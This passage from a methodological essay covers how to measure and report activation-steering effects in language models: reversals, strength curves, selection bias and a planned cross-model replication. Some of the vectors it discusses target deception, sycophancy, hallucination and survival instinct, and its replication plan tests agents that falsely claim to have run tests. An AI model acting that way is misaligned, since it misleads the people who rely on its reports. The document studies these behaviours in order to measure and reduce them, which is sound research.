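|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| B | −1.5 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| C | 0.0 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| D | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| E | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Average | −0.18 | 0.60 | 1.42 | 0.8 |

The effect is reversed on two of the five questions, although the averages rise steadily and would look convincing on a graph. On question E, adding the vector lowers the probability of an honest answer from 73 to 60 per cent.

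A large share of reversed inputs can have different causes. If a vector does almost nothing, its effects scatter around zero, so about half of the inputs count as reversed even though the vector barely changes the model's behaviour on any of them. A vector can also have strong effects in opposite directions on two groups of questions. Tan and colleagues found this pattern mostly in the sets that were hard to steer. A histogram of the slopes shows which case applies.

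Some of the reversals came from the answer format. The vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) worked better when the corrigible answer was option B, and a vector for self-awareness worked better when the target answer was option A. Tan and colleagues had randomized the letters when they built the vectors, so balancing the training data does not remove the problem. In some sets, the letter and the choice between "yes" and "no" explained much of the variation in the vector's effect between questions, but in others they left most of it unexplained.

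They also built vectors under some instructions and applied them under different ones. Sets that steered well in the original setting usually steered well in the new one, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama 2 7B Chat and 0.69 in Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. Transfer tended to be worse where the unsteered model behaved differently in the two settings. That correlation was weak, but it points to a problem, because people usually want a vector where the model does not already behave as they wish.

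### What predicts reversals

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) asked whether better training prompts would help. They built vectors for 36 of these question sets in seven ways, varying whether the prompt included an instruction, five worked examples or the answer. All seven types of prompt had a positive effect on average, and none was clearly best. The effect was reversed on roughly a third of the test questions, ranging from 3 to 50 per cent across the sets.

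If the effects in one set follow a bell curve, the average effect is a little under half the standard deviation between questions when the reversal rate is a third, and nearly twice the standard deviation when the rate is 3 per cent. Two vectors with the same average effect can therefore differ greatly in how reliably they work on a single prompt.

Vectors built from the same questions with different types of prompt performed about equally well, even when they were almost perpendicular (cosines as low as 0.07). So a vector that raises the honesty score is not necessarily "the" honesty direction, since a very different one may raise the score just as much.

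Braun's thesis, which extends this work, is the source of the earlier finding that vectors steer better when the training pairs' differences point in similar directions. The measure is directional agreement, the average cosine between each pair's difference in activations and the final vector. In the three-dimensional example used earlier to introduce steering, the differences were (2, 1, 1) and (2, −1, 1) and the vector was (2, 0, 1), so the agreement is 0.91. A second predictor is separability. Braun projects the positive and negative activations onto the line through their two averages and computes

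d′ = |mean of positives − mean of negatives| / √(average of the two variances)

This is the same calculation as the effect size d, applied to activations. Across the 36 sets, higher values of either measure correlated with larger effects and fewer reversals.

These findings are not fully independent, because both of Braun's studies used Llama 2 7B Chat and question sets from the same collection that Tan and colleagues had used. Reversals are clearly common in that setting, but it is much less clear how common they are when current models write free text.

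Braun's separability measures may fail on free text, but the poor predictions from distance mentioned earlier do not show that they do. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) reports a correlation of −0.05 between the distance separating positive from negative examples and the steered model's trait score, across 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. Bas and Novak used the raw distance, without dividing it by the spread, and compared it with the score the model reached rather than with the change that steering produced. A model that is already agreeable will score high on agreeableness whatever the vector does.

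### Reversals in sampled text

Log-odds are the same every time a researcher runs a given prompt, so even a small negative change is real. Sampled text varies from run to run, so some prompts can look reversed by chance. If a vector raises the probability of an honest answer from 60 to 70 per cent on every prompt, a researcher who runs each prompt once without the vector and once with it will see about 18 per cent of prompts go from honest to dishonest (0.6 × 0.3), even though the vector helped on all of them.

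Repeated runs reduce the problem slowly. With 20 runs per condition, about a fifth of the prompts would still appear reversed, and it takes around 200 runs to get below 2 per cent. A safeguard that takes less compute is to compare two batches of unsteered runs with each other. In this example, single unsteered runs would disagree in the "reversed" direction on 24 per cent of prompts, so an observed rate of 18 per cent would not be a concern.

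### The shape of the strength curve

A slope summarizes the effect well only while the curve is roughly straight. Bas and Novak tested steering strengths from 1 to 20 on personality traits, stock characters such as pirates, misaligned behaviours such as deception, formatting habits and public figures such as Marie Curie. GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait, for coherence and for relevance to the question. As the strength increased, the trait score usually rose and then fell, while coherence and relevance dropped.

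Over that whole range, most of the stock characters, traits and other behaviours had a negative slope, even though many of their vectors worked at low strengths. If trait scores at strengths of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were 20, 70, 50, 20 and 5, the fitted slope would be −4 per unit. A reader who saw only the slope would conclude that the vector suppresses the trait, although it raises the score by 50 points at a strength of 2.

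The same difficulty affects comparisons between settings. Researchers usually test steering in single replies, but people increasingly run models as agents that take many steps and use tools. Pinto (2026), in *Present but Rescaled*, gave models the same requests as plain chat and inside an agent format, where the model alternates between written reasoning and tool calls. The main outcome was how often the model refused. Pinto first summarized the results as a ratio:

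T = effect of the vector in the agent / effect of the vector in chat

Among the six models with usable estimates in the main comparison, T ranged from 0.43 in Yi-1.5-9B to 2.00 in Gemma-2-9B. The first version of the paper concluded that the effect of moving to an agent has "no universal sign". Pinto has since withdrawn that phrase, because a ratio of 0.43 means the vector had a weaker effect in the same direction. A reversal would have made the ratio negative, but every estimate was positive.

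The revised paper also argues that a ratio taken at one strength cannot distinguish a vector that works at a lower strength from one with a larger maximum effect. For example, two S-shaped curves might both run from 0 to 100 per cent, with the effect reaching 50 per cent at a strength of 8 in chat and 6 in the agent.

| Strength | Chat | Agent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12% | 50% | 4.2 |
| 8 | 50% | 88% | 1.8 |
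| 12 | 98% | 100% | 1.0 |

A researcher could use this one pair of curves to report either that the effect quadruples in agents or that it does not change. Pinto now compares the strengths at which each curve reaches its midpoint. Most models reached the midpoint at a lower strength as agents. Llama-3.1-8B needed a higher strength, but that exception is no longer statistically significant under a stricter rule about which strengths to include. The two formats also differed in more than tool use, because the chat prompt contained an instruction about complying that the agent prompt lacked.

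These results show that a strength chosen in chat may be too weak or too strong elsewhere, so a claim about agents needs its own curve of effect against strength. The results concern refusal, so they do not show how an honesty vector would behave in an agent.

### Probabilities, choices and judges

A steering vector's effect can look large or small depending on how the researcher scores the answer. Suppose a vector raises the log-odds of the honest answer from −2 to −0.5 on one question. The probability of the honest answer rises from 12 to 38 per cent, but a model that always gives its most probable answer still gives the dishonest one. On another question, the log-odds rise only from −0.2 to 0.2. The probability rises by 10 points and the chosen answer flips. A researcher who counts only chosen answers would score the second question as a complete success and the first as no effect, even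 though the vector raised the probability of the honest answer much more on the first.

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, steered Llama 2 7B Chat towards short-sightedness and asked whether it would like a car now or a better one in a year. The steered model chose to wait, so the vector seemed to have failed. But at the word that decided the answer, "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39, so the model could easily have chosen the immediate car on another run.

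They also found that success on multiple-choice questions may not carry over to free text. A model steered to be corrigible authorized a change to its tone when given two options, but when asked the same question without the options, it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorization. Pres and colleagues argue that an evaluation should use open-ended text, account for the model's confidence, allow comparison between behaviours and include the unsteered model as a baseline.

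One method uses 50 open-ended prompts per behaviour, each with one continuation that shows the behaviour and one that does not. It measures how steering changes the likelihood of each continuation, concentrating on the cases where the unsteered model least favours the behaviour. This distinguishes promoting a behaviour from suppressing its opposite. The short-sightedness vector made both kinds of continuation less likely, and the corrigibility vector did not make corrigible continuations more likely. A different technique, which alters selected attention heads, made true statements more likely and false ones less likely.

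Pres and colleagues conclude that earlier reports overstated some effects, and their evidence supports this for corrigibility. But GPT-4 wrote the continuations, so the method measures how Llama rates text that it might never produce. Multiple-choice tests can also understate an effect, as they did for the sycophancy vector that Gao and colleagues tested in both formats.

To count choices in free text, a program or a judge must classify each answer. Pinto's classifier agreed with human labels on 83.8 per cent of a sample of 100. If its errors are equally common in both directions, they shrink a true difference of 30 percentage points to a measured difference of about 20. If steering makes errors more common in one direction, for instance because the classifier labels garbled text as a refusal, they can also create a difference that does not exist.

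Judge scores reflect more of what readers care about, but the average depends on which answers the researcher includes, just as the blackmail rate depended on which runs were counted when some were incoherent. Bas and Novak treated an answer as missing if the judge declined to score it or gave no clear number. The safest course is to report how many answers are missing at each steering strength and to recalculate the result counting them all as failures.

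### A plain instruction as the baseline

Anyone who wants a model to be more honest can simply ask, so a vector should at least face a comparison with an instruction. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, made this comparison for 500 concepts at each of two layers in two Gemma 2 models. A judge gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the user's instruction and for fluency. The total is the harmonic mean of the three:

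score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets an overall score of 1.5, and a 0 on any of the three makes the overall score 0. If a vector forces the concept into an answer that ignores the question, that answer therefore gets 0. Wu and colleagues also tested how well most of the methods could recognize a concept in existing text, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

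| Method | Recognizing the concept | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of retraining | not tested | 0.615 |
| Vector trained to steer and detect (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The standard steering vector, the difference between averages, detected concepts better than any other method but steered about a quarter as well as a prompt. The linear probe was nearly as good at detection but almost useless for steering. Walsh and Barkett found the same gap between detection and steering for gambling, and these results show it across hundreds of concepts.

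The standard vector's low score is partly due to the data Wu and colleagues used to build it. GPT-4o-mini wrote the examples that contained the concept, while the Gemma model being steered wrote the ones that did not, in reply to other instructions. Each vector therefore also captured the difference between the two models' styles. Vectors built from well-matched pairs might have scored higher. But the trained vector used the same data and scored more than twice as high, so the method of building the vector also matters.

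AxBench also measures wording far more than behaviour. Its concepts come from the labels of sparse autoencoder features, which often describe particular words or topics. A model can easily follow an instruction to mention baseball, but honesty under pressure is a different kind of target. Even so, the result means that a rise over the unsteered model doesn't prove that steering is an effective way to control a model.

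Later work has narrowed the gap but not closed it. Jørgensen and Hansen labelled sparse autoencoder features by matching them to the tags on Stack Exchange posts, and came close to LoRA's score. But they first discarded features that a separate measure predicted would steer badly, then kept only the 50 best matches from each forum. Wu and colleagues had not screened their concepts this way. Prompting's advantage may also grow with model size. From the smaller Gemma to the larger one, the score for prompting rose from about 0.7 to 1.07, while the trained vector's best score stayed at 0.63.

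Bas and Novak provide the best case for steering. The table gives their average trait scores for the steered model and for the same model instructed to adopt the persona.

| Behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

They conclude that steering suits dispositions better than roles that require knowledge. For hallucination, the vector beat the instruction by more than 60 points. Models may not fully follow an instruction to make things up because their training discourages it. If so, a vector would have an advantage over instructions for bad behaviour but not for virtues, which models usually adopt on request. Panickssery and colleagues' survival-instinct vector also beat its prompt, and developers discourage that trait too.

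The trait scores don't account for the coherence and relevance lost through steering. Averaged over all behaviours, steering scored 49 for coherence and 44 for relevance, while prompting scored about 88 and at least 79. Combining these averages with the personality trait scores in the AxBench formula gives roughly 56 for steering and 85 for prompting. The calculation is rough because steering may have reduced coherence and relevance less for personality traits than for behaviours overall, but it shows how steering can score slightly higher on the trait and still score much lower overall.

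### What to report

A study should first report the paired difference, which is each prompt's result with the vector minus its result without it. Suppose the honesty rate varies across 200 prompts with a standard deviation of 35 points, but the vector's effect varies with a standard deviation of only 25. The margin of error is then about 7 points if the analysis ignores the pairing and 3.5 if it uses it. The confidence interval should be based on the number of prompts, not the number of runs. A standardized effect size should likewise be calculated using the spread between prompts. Berg and Lulla got a d of 10.62 because they divided by the spread between repeated runs.

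One table can show the other essentials. The results here are invented for an example in which an honesty vector is tested on 200 prompts, with many runs per prompt. Incoherent answers count as untruthful.

| | No steering | Strength 1 | Strength 2 | Strength 3 | Plain instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful answers | 60% | 66% | 74% | 51% | 81% |
| Paired difference in points (95% interval) | – | +6 (3 to 9) | +14 (10 to 18) | −9 (−15 to −3) | +21 (17 to 25) |
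| Prompts reversed | – | 12% | 18% | 47% | 6% |
| Coherent answers | 99% | 98% | 93% | 61% | 99% |
| Accuracy on a general exam | 70% | 70% | 68% | 55% | 70% |

At its best strength, this vector has two thirds of the instruction's effect, reverses three times as many prompts, and slightly reduces the model's coherence and general ability. It could still be worth using where an instruction would fail, such as when a system prompt orders the model to lie. To claim that advantage, the researcher would have to test the plain instruction under the same system prompt, and also test the instruction and the vector together.

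The full curve of effect against strength matters even if only one strength works, because it shows how far the strength can be raised before the text breaks down. Researchers who pick the best strength after seeing the results should say so and test it on new prompts. They should also publish the results for each prompt. An 18 per cent reversal rate may be tolerable if the prompts that reverse the effect have nothing in common, but not if they are the ones that most strongly encourage lying.

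## How choices made after seeing results inflate an effect

A researcher who tries many versions of a steering experiment and reports the best one will usually report too large an effect, even if every version was reasonable. Psychologists call the available choices "researcher degrees of freedom". The exaggeration is large at the sample sizes common in steering research.

### The choices in one study

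*Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) lists 15 choices involved in building and applying a vector, from the number of contrastive pairs to the sampling temperature. The list leaves out the test prompts, the judge model and the treatment of broken outputs. The table counts the options in a modest hypothetical study.

| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive pairs | Single statements, or dialogues | 2 |
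| Recipe | Difference between averages, or main direction of variation | 2 |
| Layer | Every third layer of a 30-layer model | 10 |
| Strength | Low, medium, high | 3 |
| Token positions | The answer only, or the prompt as well | 2 |
| Model | Two open models | 2 |
| Test prompts | The team's own, or a published benchmark | 2 |
| Judge and its wording | Yes or no, or a score from 0 to 100 | 2 |
| Broken outputs | Dropped, or counted as failures | 2 |
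| Stopping point | 50 runs, or 100 | 2 |

Multiplied together, these give 7,680 versions of the study.

Some of the choices make a large, real difference. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) varied only the text and token positions from which they read the activations. Across three models, steering succeeded an average of 48 per cent of the time when they read activations at the last token of a prompt that asked for the behaviour, and 20 per cent when they averaged activations over a finished answer that showed it. Earlier researchers had used methods similar to both.

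There is no standard choice of layer either. *SteeringSafety* (2025) found little agreement between methods on the best layer. In one test on Qwen2.5-3B, five methods did best at layers 11, 25, 15, 11 and 21, with scores between 0.835 and 0.864.

Other choices don't require new runs. Suppose a model answers honestly in 25 of 50 runs without steering. With the vector, 25 answers are honest, 12 are dishonest and 13 are garbled. If the researcher counts garbled answers as failures, the honesty rate doesn't change, but if the researcher drops them, it rises by 18 points, to 25 out of 37.

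Deciding when to stop collecting data by looking at the results also makes false positives more likely. A researcher who tests for significance after each of five equal batches, and stops at the first significant result, has about a 14 per cent chance of a false positive instead of 5 per cent.

### The best of 30 settings

Suppose a vector does nothing, and the model answers honestly half the time whatever the researcher adds. The researcher tries ten layers at three strengths, with 50 runs for each of the 30 settings. The standard error of each measured rate is

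√(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) = 0.071

or about 7 percentage points. The chance that one setting's measured rate falls less than z standard errors above the true rate is Φ(z), the cumulative normal distribution. If the settings vary independently, the chance that all 30 do so is Φ(z)³⁰. This equals one half when Φ(z) = 0.977, which puts z at 2.0. The best setting therefore has an even chance of landing at least two standard errors, or 14 points, above the truth. The average for the best setting is slightly higher, at 2.04 standard errors:

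2.04 × 7.07 = 14.4 points

So the researcher should expect to find a setting with about 64 per cent honest answers even if the vector does nothing. In 39 per cent of such searches, at least one setting reaches 33 honest answers out of 50, which is significant in a standard test against a rate of 50 per cent (p = 0.03).

Real searches can be larger. A full sweep over layers and strengths in *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) took 110 steered runs, each testing one setting. The table gives the expected inflation, in percentage points, for searches of different sizes.

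| Runs per setting | 5 settings | 30 settings | 110 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8.2 | 14.4 | 18.0 |
| 200 | 4.1 | 7.2 | 9.0 |
| 1,000 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.0 |

Adding runs reduces the inflation more than testing fewer settings does. Quadrupling the number of runs halves the inflation, while cutting the settings from 110 to 30 reduces it by only a fifth.

These figures are too high if the settings share their errors, as they usually do. When a researcher tests every setting on the same prompts, an easy batch of prompts raises all the rates together, so it doesn't favour any one setting. If the errors of any two settings have correlation ρ, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With 30 settings and 50 runs each, it falls from 14 points to 10 at a correlation of 0.5, and to less than 5 at 0.9.

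The inflation also shrinks when one setting really is much better than the rest. If a vector raises honesty to 80 per cent at one layer and does nothing elsewhere, that layer will nearly always score highest, and luck will add very little to its score.

The pattern across layers gives a rough hint of whether luck explains a strong result. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) reports a sweep of 31 layers at three strengths, with 100 requests for each of the 93 settings. All three qualities the judge scored responded strongly at layers 11 to 13. Strong responses across neighbouring layers are less likely to be luck than one isolated peak, although shared errors can also produce them.

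### Testing the winner on fresh prompts

Testing the winning setting again on new prompts removes the inflation. The luck that made it win does not carry over, so the expected rate for the useless vector returns to 50 per cent. Repeating the old prompts is not enough, because the winning setting may happen to suit them. The retest also needs many runs, since its margin of error is 14 percentage points with 50 runs and 5 with 400.

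*Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* compares detectors trained on examples of bad behaviour written by steered models with detectors trained on examples obtained by prompting. The experiment covered four behaviours, four ways of building the vector and seven strengths, for a total of 112 steered versions. For three of the four behaviours, the best steered version beat prompting, but only 29 of the 112 versions did.

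For hallucination, 2 of the 28 versions beat prompting, and the better of them scored 0.991 against 0.989, where 1 is perfect. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* also gives each version's score on separate validation data. A researcher who picked the version with the best validation score would have scored 0.988 on the test, slightly worse than prompting. For sycophancy and unfaithfulness, steering still beats prompting when the version is picked this way.

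Choosing settings after seeing the results sometimes inflates an effect only slightly. Ye and colleagues reported the best score over a grid of layers and strengths, and acknowledged that this may overstate what a single setting chosen in advance would achieve. When they chose the settings on some questions and tested them on others, the gap in success rate between their two recipes shrank by only 2 to 3 points, from 22–31 points across the three models to 20–29. But both recipes had benefited from the same search, so much of the inflation had probably already cancelled out of the gap, and each recipe's own success rate may be inflated by more.

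### One path through many

Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn popularized the idea of researcher degrees of freedom, the choices researchers make while collecting and analysing data, in a 2011 paper. They showed that these choices can produce false results by making it appear that listening to a Beatles song made people younger. Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken argued in 2013 that this problem, which they called the garden of forking paths, can arise even when nobody searches for a good result. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) summarizes their argument by saying that a p-value can be invalid even if the researcher ran only one test, because the data influenced the choice of test.

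A steering researcher might find that an honesty vector does nothing, notice that the answers are garbled, lower the strength and get a clear effect. Each step is sensible, and the researcher has tried only two settings. But the researcher would have stopped at the first setting if it had worked, so there were two chances to find an effect, and the p-value for the second attempt doesn't account for the first.

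Zolfaghari (2026) discloses a change of this kind in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*. The paper studies "synthetic dishonesty", which means training a model to give wrong answers without assuming that it knows the right ones. Zolfaghari trained two versions of each of five models, one on correct answers and one on plausible wrong answers. The difference between their average activations gave a dishonesty direction, which Zolfaghari added to the honest version while it answered questions.

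In a pilot with a fixed steering strength, the effect was exactly zero in two of seven runs. Zolfaghari then rescaled the strength to the typical size of each model's activations. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers after rescaling, with 60 answers per condition. It includes one of the three runs on Gemma-2-2B.

| Model | Strength −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55 | 78 | 53 | 80 | 80 |
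| Gemma-2-9B | 58 | 43 | 43 | 60 | 62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57 | 50 | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 70 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 72 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 50 | 55 | 50 | 48 | 55 |

The effects were no longer zero, but they were uneven and mostly small. In Gemma-2-2B, wrong answers became more common whether Zolfaghari added the direction or subtracted it. Strength 2 differs from strength −2 by 1.7 points and from no steering by 25 points. Either comparison would have been defensible if chosen in advance.

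A less careful author could also have reported only that adding the direction to Llama raised wrong answers from 53 to 80 per cent, a statistically significant increase. But subtracting it at strength 1 had nearly the same effect. Zolfaghari read a sample of the outputs and found that most of Llama's steered examples were repeated strings of tokens. The automatic score measured how closely an answer resembled the correct and incorrect reference answers, so it means little for such text. Zolfaghari draws no conclusion about whether the direction affects honesty.

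Rescaling was a sensible correction, but it was still a choice prompted by a disappointing result. If the pilot had shown a clear effect, the experiment might have ended there.

### Publishing only significant results

Selective publication inflates effects even if every team fixes its setting in advance and runs a single test. Suppose a vector truly raises the share of honest answers by 5 points, from 50 to 55 per cent. Many teams test it, each with 100 runs with the vector and 100 without. The standard error of the difference is about 7 points, so a team needs a rise of about 14 points to reach significance. If teams publish only significant rises, every published estimate will be at least about 14 points, nearly three times the true effect.

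| Runs per condition | Chance of a significant rise | Smallest significant rise | Average significant rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11% | 13.9 points | 17 points |
| 400 | 29% | 6.9 points | 9 points |
| 1,600 | 81% | 3.5 points | 5.6 points |

With 100 runs per condition, the average published effect is more than three times the true effect. Small samples and selective publication inflated early estimates in human priming research in much the same way. With 1,600 runs per condition, most studies succeed and the average published effect is close to the true one.

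Fresh prompts do not correct for selective publication, because each team's estimate was already unbiased before anyone decided which ones to publish. Readers also need the studies that did not reach significance, or studies large enough that few fail to reach it. The two kinds of selection can compound when a team picks its best setting and then publishes only if that setting reaches significance.

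### How far defensible analyses disagree

In a multiverse analysis, which Sara Steegen and colleagues introduced in 2016, the researcher runs every defensible combination of choices and reports all the results. Cassee and Feldt (2025), in *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research*, did this for an earlier study that Cassee co-wrote. That study had found that after software projects began testing new code automatically, developers commented less on one another's code but made as many changes to it as before. Cassee and Feldt varied nine choices, such as how long a period each data point covered, and ran 3,072 analyses. Only six (0.2 per cent) matched the original study on all four outcomes.

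That figure makes the original finding look more fragile than it is. A match required all 12 estimates to have the same sign and significance as in the original. In about a third of the analyses, at least one of the statistical models could not be fitted. Taken separately, each of the two outcomes about comments matched in about a fifth of the analyses. All six matches used 45-day periods, while the original used 30-day periods, so either the criterion was extremely strict or the new analysis differed from the original in some other way.

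Changing only the length of the periods altered the overall result in 86 per cent of comparisons. Changing only the number of digits to which the software rounded the data still altered it in 2 per cent.

Independent analysts also reach different results when they come up with the analysis choices themselves. In a 2018 project, 29 teams used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. Their estimates ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card for darker-skinned players to almost three times the odds, according to Balaji and colleagues.

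In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had AI agents carry out 4,946 complete analyses across the same football data and two other datasets. They told some agents that the hypothesis was implausible and explicitly encouraged others to search for an analysis that supported it. The share of analyses supporting the hypothesis differed between these two groups by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Telling agents only that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made a much smaller difference.

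An AI auditor rejected a third of all the analyses, including more than half of those from agents told to look for support. These rejections narrowed the gap but did not close it. The result applies directly to steering research, because a team may well ask a coding agent to find a layer where its honesty vector works.

In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 AI agents answer six questions about ten years of trading in one investment fund, and traced the agents' disagreements to particular choices. Whether agents measured trading volume in dollars or shares explained 95 per cent of the variation in their answers about whether volume had risen. Agents that used dollars typically found a rise of 6.1 per cent a year, while those that used shares typically found a fall of 4.6 per cent.

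Written reviews by other AI agents led 42 per cent of agents to change a measure, but the results varied about as much as before. Seeing the five top-rated reports reduced disagreement between agents that used the same kind of measure, apparently because they imitated the reports. On the question about trading volume, 87 per cent of agents using dollars switched to shares, while 68 per cent of those using shares switched to dollars. Agreement between AI analysts who have seen one another's work is therefore poor evidence that a result is robust.

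AI analysts may also understate how much people would disagree. All 150 agents fitted the same type of trend line, but 58 per cent of the human teams in an earlier study of similar questions used a different approach. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) found that the spread of AI re-analyses broadly followed the spread of human ones, but the AI estimates were closer to the originally published effects than to the human re-analyses.

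AI makes it cheap to run a multiverse analysis, which repeats a study's analysis under many defensible choices. Gao and Xiao had AI agents list and screen such choices for ten published papers and then run 1,755 analyses, at a median cost of $56 per paper. The effects usually kept their direction but often lost statistical significance. For two papers, none of the analyses supported the headline result.

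A steering team could do the same for its judge's wording and its rule about broken outputs, since both only require rescoring saved text. For layers and strengths, though, the share of settings that work matters much less than whether the same settings work on new prompts. A vector that works only at layers 11 to 13 out of 31 isn't necessarily fragile, since a concept may only be steerable at a certain depth.

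### Tuning as engineering

Tuning is ordinary engineering, and someone who wants a model to refuse fewer harmless requests has good reason to try 110 settings and keep the best. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) describes a separate sweep of settings for each task as the standard solution, and recommends a very small tuning set when computing power is limited. A small set makes a poor choice of setting more likely, but it does not bias the result if the researcher then measures performance on data not used in the search.

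*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), a study of sycophancy, tuned each vector's strength on half of the questions, fixed it, and tested it mostly on the other half, though 12 to 15 per cent of the test questions had also been used for tuning. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in mathematics, was stricter. It recorded its predictions and pass marks before computing any results on the held-out data, tested the results against each mark only once, and reported the misses.

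Held-out data only work as a test while nobody uses them to choose the vector. Suppose a team gets a poor test result, changes the vector and tests again on the same prompts. By the thirtieth attempt, those prompts have become another tuning set, and with 50 runs per attempt the expected inflation is again up to 14 points.

A researcher can also choose the layer without looking at any steering results. *Sweep Less, Steer More* ranks layers by d′, which measures how well a model's activations separate positive from negative examples. For one way of building vectors, testing only the top-ranked layer took 5 runs instead of 110 and achieved a median of 89 per cent of the best layer's improvement. Some of the 11 per cent shortfall may not be real, because the best of 110 results is probably partly due to luck.

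Successful tuning supports the claim that a particular vector, at a particular layer and strength, makes a particular model more honest on new prompts. To show that the concept of honesty is responsible, the researcher still has to compare that vector with control vectors that were tuned equally. To show that steering works better than prompting, the researcher also has to tune the prompt. The detector experiment made 28 attempts to produce each behaviour by steering and only one by prompting.

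## Designing a preregistered replication across models

A steering result that holds up on fresh prompts and against equally tuned controls is still evidence about only one model. To learn whether it holds for others, researchers have to repeat the experiment on a sample of models, following a plan they fix before collecting any data.

A replication could test the claim that an honesty vector reduces false reports by AI agents. In each trial, an agent works through a task with software tools and then tells the user what it did. Each task includes a failure, such as a broken test server, so the agent must either admit that it never ran the tests or pretend that it did. The prompt doesn't tell the agent to lie, so the vector can't work by weakening an order to lie, as Herbster and colleagues' vector may largely have done.

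The table sets out a plan for this example. Another team could reasonably choose other thresholds, as long as it did so in advance.

| Item | What the plan fixes |
|---|---|
| Claim | Adding the vector lowers the share of final reports that contradict the log of what the agent did |
| Models | The newest open-weight model with 7 to 80 billion parameters from each of 12 developers |
| Vector | One recipe for all models, using pairs in which the honest answer is unwelcome only half the time |
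| Tasks | 100 for tuning and 200 for testing, of eight kinds, written by people outside the team |
| Layer and strength | Chosen for each model by the same search on the tuning tasks |
| Comparison conditions | No steering, a plain honesty instruction, two random vectors, two unrelated-contrast vectors, a caution vector and a disobedience vector |
| Positive control | An instruction to quote the log for every step |
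| Judge | A model that sees the log and the report but not the condition; two people label 600 of the same reports |
| Exclusions | None once the agent has finished the task |
| Smallest effect that matters | A drop of 10 percentage points, averaged over models |

### The claim and its outcome

The team should steer the model only when it writes the report. If the vector were active during the task, the agent might give up earlier or try other tools, which would change what it had to confess. So the agent does each task once without steering, and the team then generates ten reports from the same transcript, one for each condition. For 12 models, that takes 2,400 agent runs and 24,000 reports. The team must also specify whether it applies the vector to the transcript as the model reads it. This plan does, because Herbster and colleagues got much larger effects when they also steered the prompt's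 tokens.

The plan counts accurate reports as well as false ones, because a model that writes nonsense makes no false reports. The claim is replicated only if accurate reports become more common. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) steered agents from one model family towards honesty. Before steering, 50 per cent of runs were honest. The honest rate peaked at a steering strength of 2.0. At 2.5, dishonesty fell further, but more runs ended without a valid outcome.

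A broader claim, such as "steering works for virtues", would also require a rule for choosing concepts. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* picked a task, layer and strength for each model because steering worked strongly there, and points out that such an experiment cannot show how often steering succeeds. To estimate how often it succeeds for virtues, a team could draw virtues at random from a published list and report the result for every one.

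### Choosing the models

A team that chooses models during a study can keep adding them until enough show the effect. *Gubernaut* (2026), a study of software that regulates agents' simulated emotions, addressed this by freezing its earlier results before adding a fourth model family, so the new family could not alter them.

Some models make too few false reports to test the claim. If a model's unsteered rate is 3 per cent, no vector can lower it by 10 points. The plan can require an unsteered rate of at least, say, 20 per cent, but the team should measure this on the tuning tasks. Screening models on the test tasks would admit some whose unsteered rate was high by luck, and steering would then seem to help even if the vector did nothing.

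In *The Quine Test*, Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman (2026) screened 20 candidate models for a study of whether one model can reproduce another's preferences from that model's description of itself. The screening usefully removed Llama 3.1 8B, for example, which changed its choice 78 per cent of the time when the two options swapped places. But Babu and colleagues admitted a model that missed one threshold by a single item, because the same model passed when another provider ran it. They disclose this exception and it seems reasonable, but a preregistered plan should include a rule for near misses.

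### How many models

In the multi-laboratory priming replications, each laboratory contributed one estimate, and the spread between laboratories showed how far the result depended on local conditions. Models can play the same part in a steering study. Write the effect measured in model i as

yᵢ = μ + uᵢ + eᵢ

where μ is the average effect across models, uᵢ is how far this model's true effect departs from that average, and eᵢ is the error from testing it a limited number of times. If u has a standard deviation of τ and e has one of σ, the standard error of the average over k unrelated models is

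SE = √((τ² + σ²) / k)

Suppose true effects vary between models with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and the estimate for each model has a standard error of 5 points. That is about the error 200 reports per condition would give if steering lowered the rate of false reports from 40 to 30 per cent. Generating four times as many reports would at best halve it. The table gives the standard error of the average effect across models, in percentage points.

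| Models | 200 reports per condition | 800 reports per condition |
|---|---|---|
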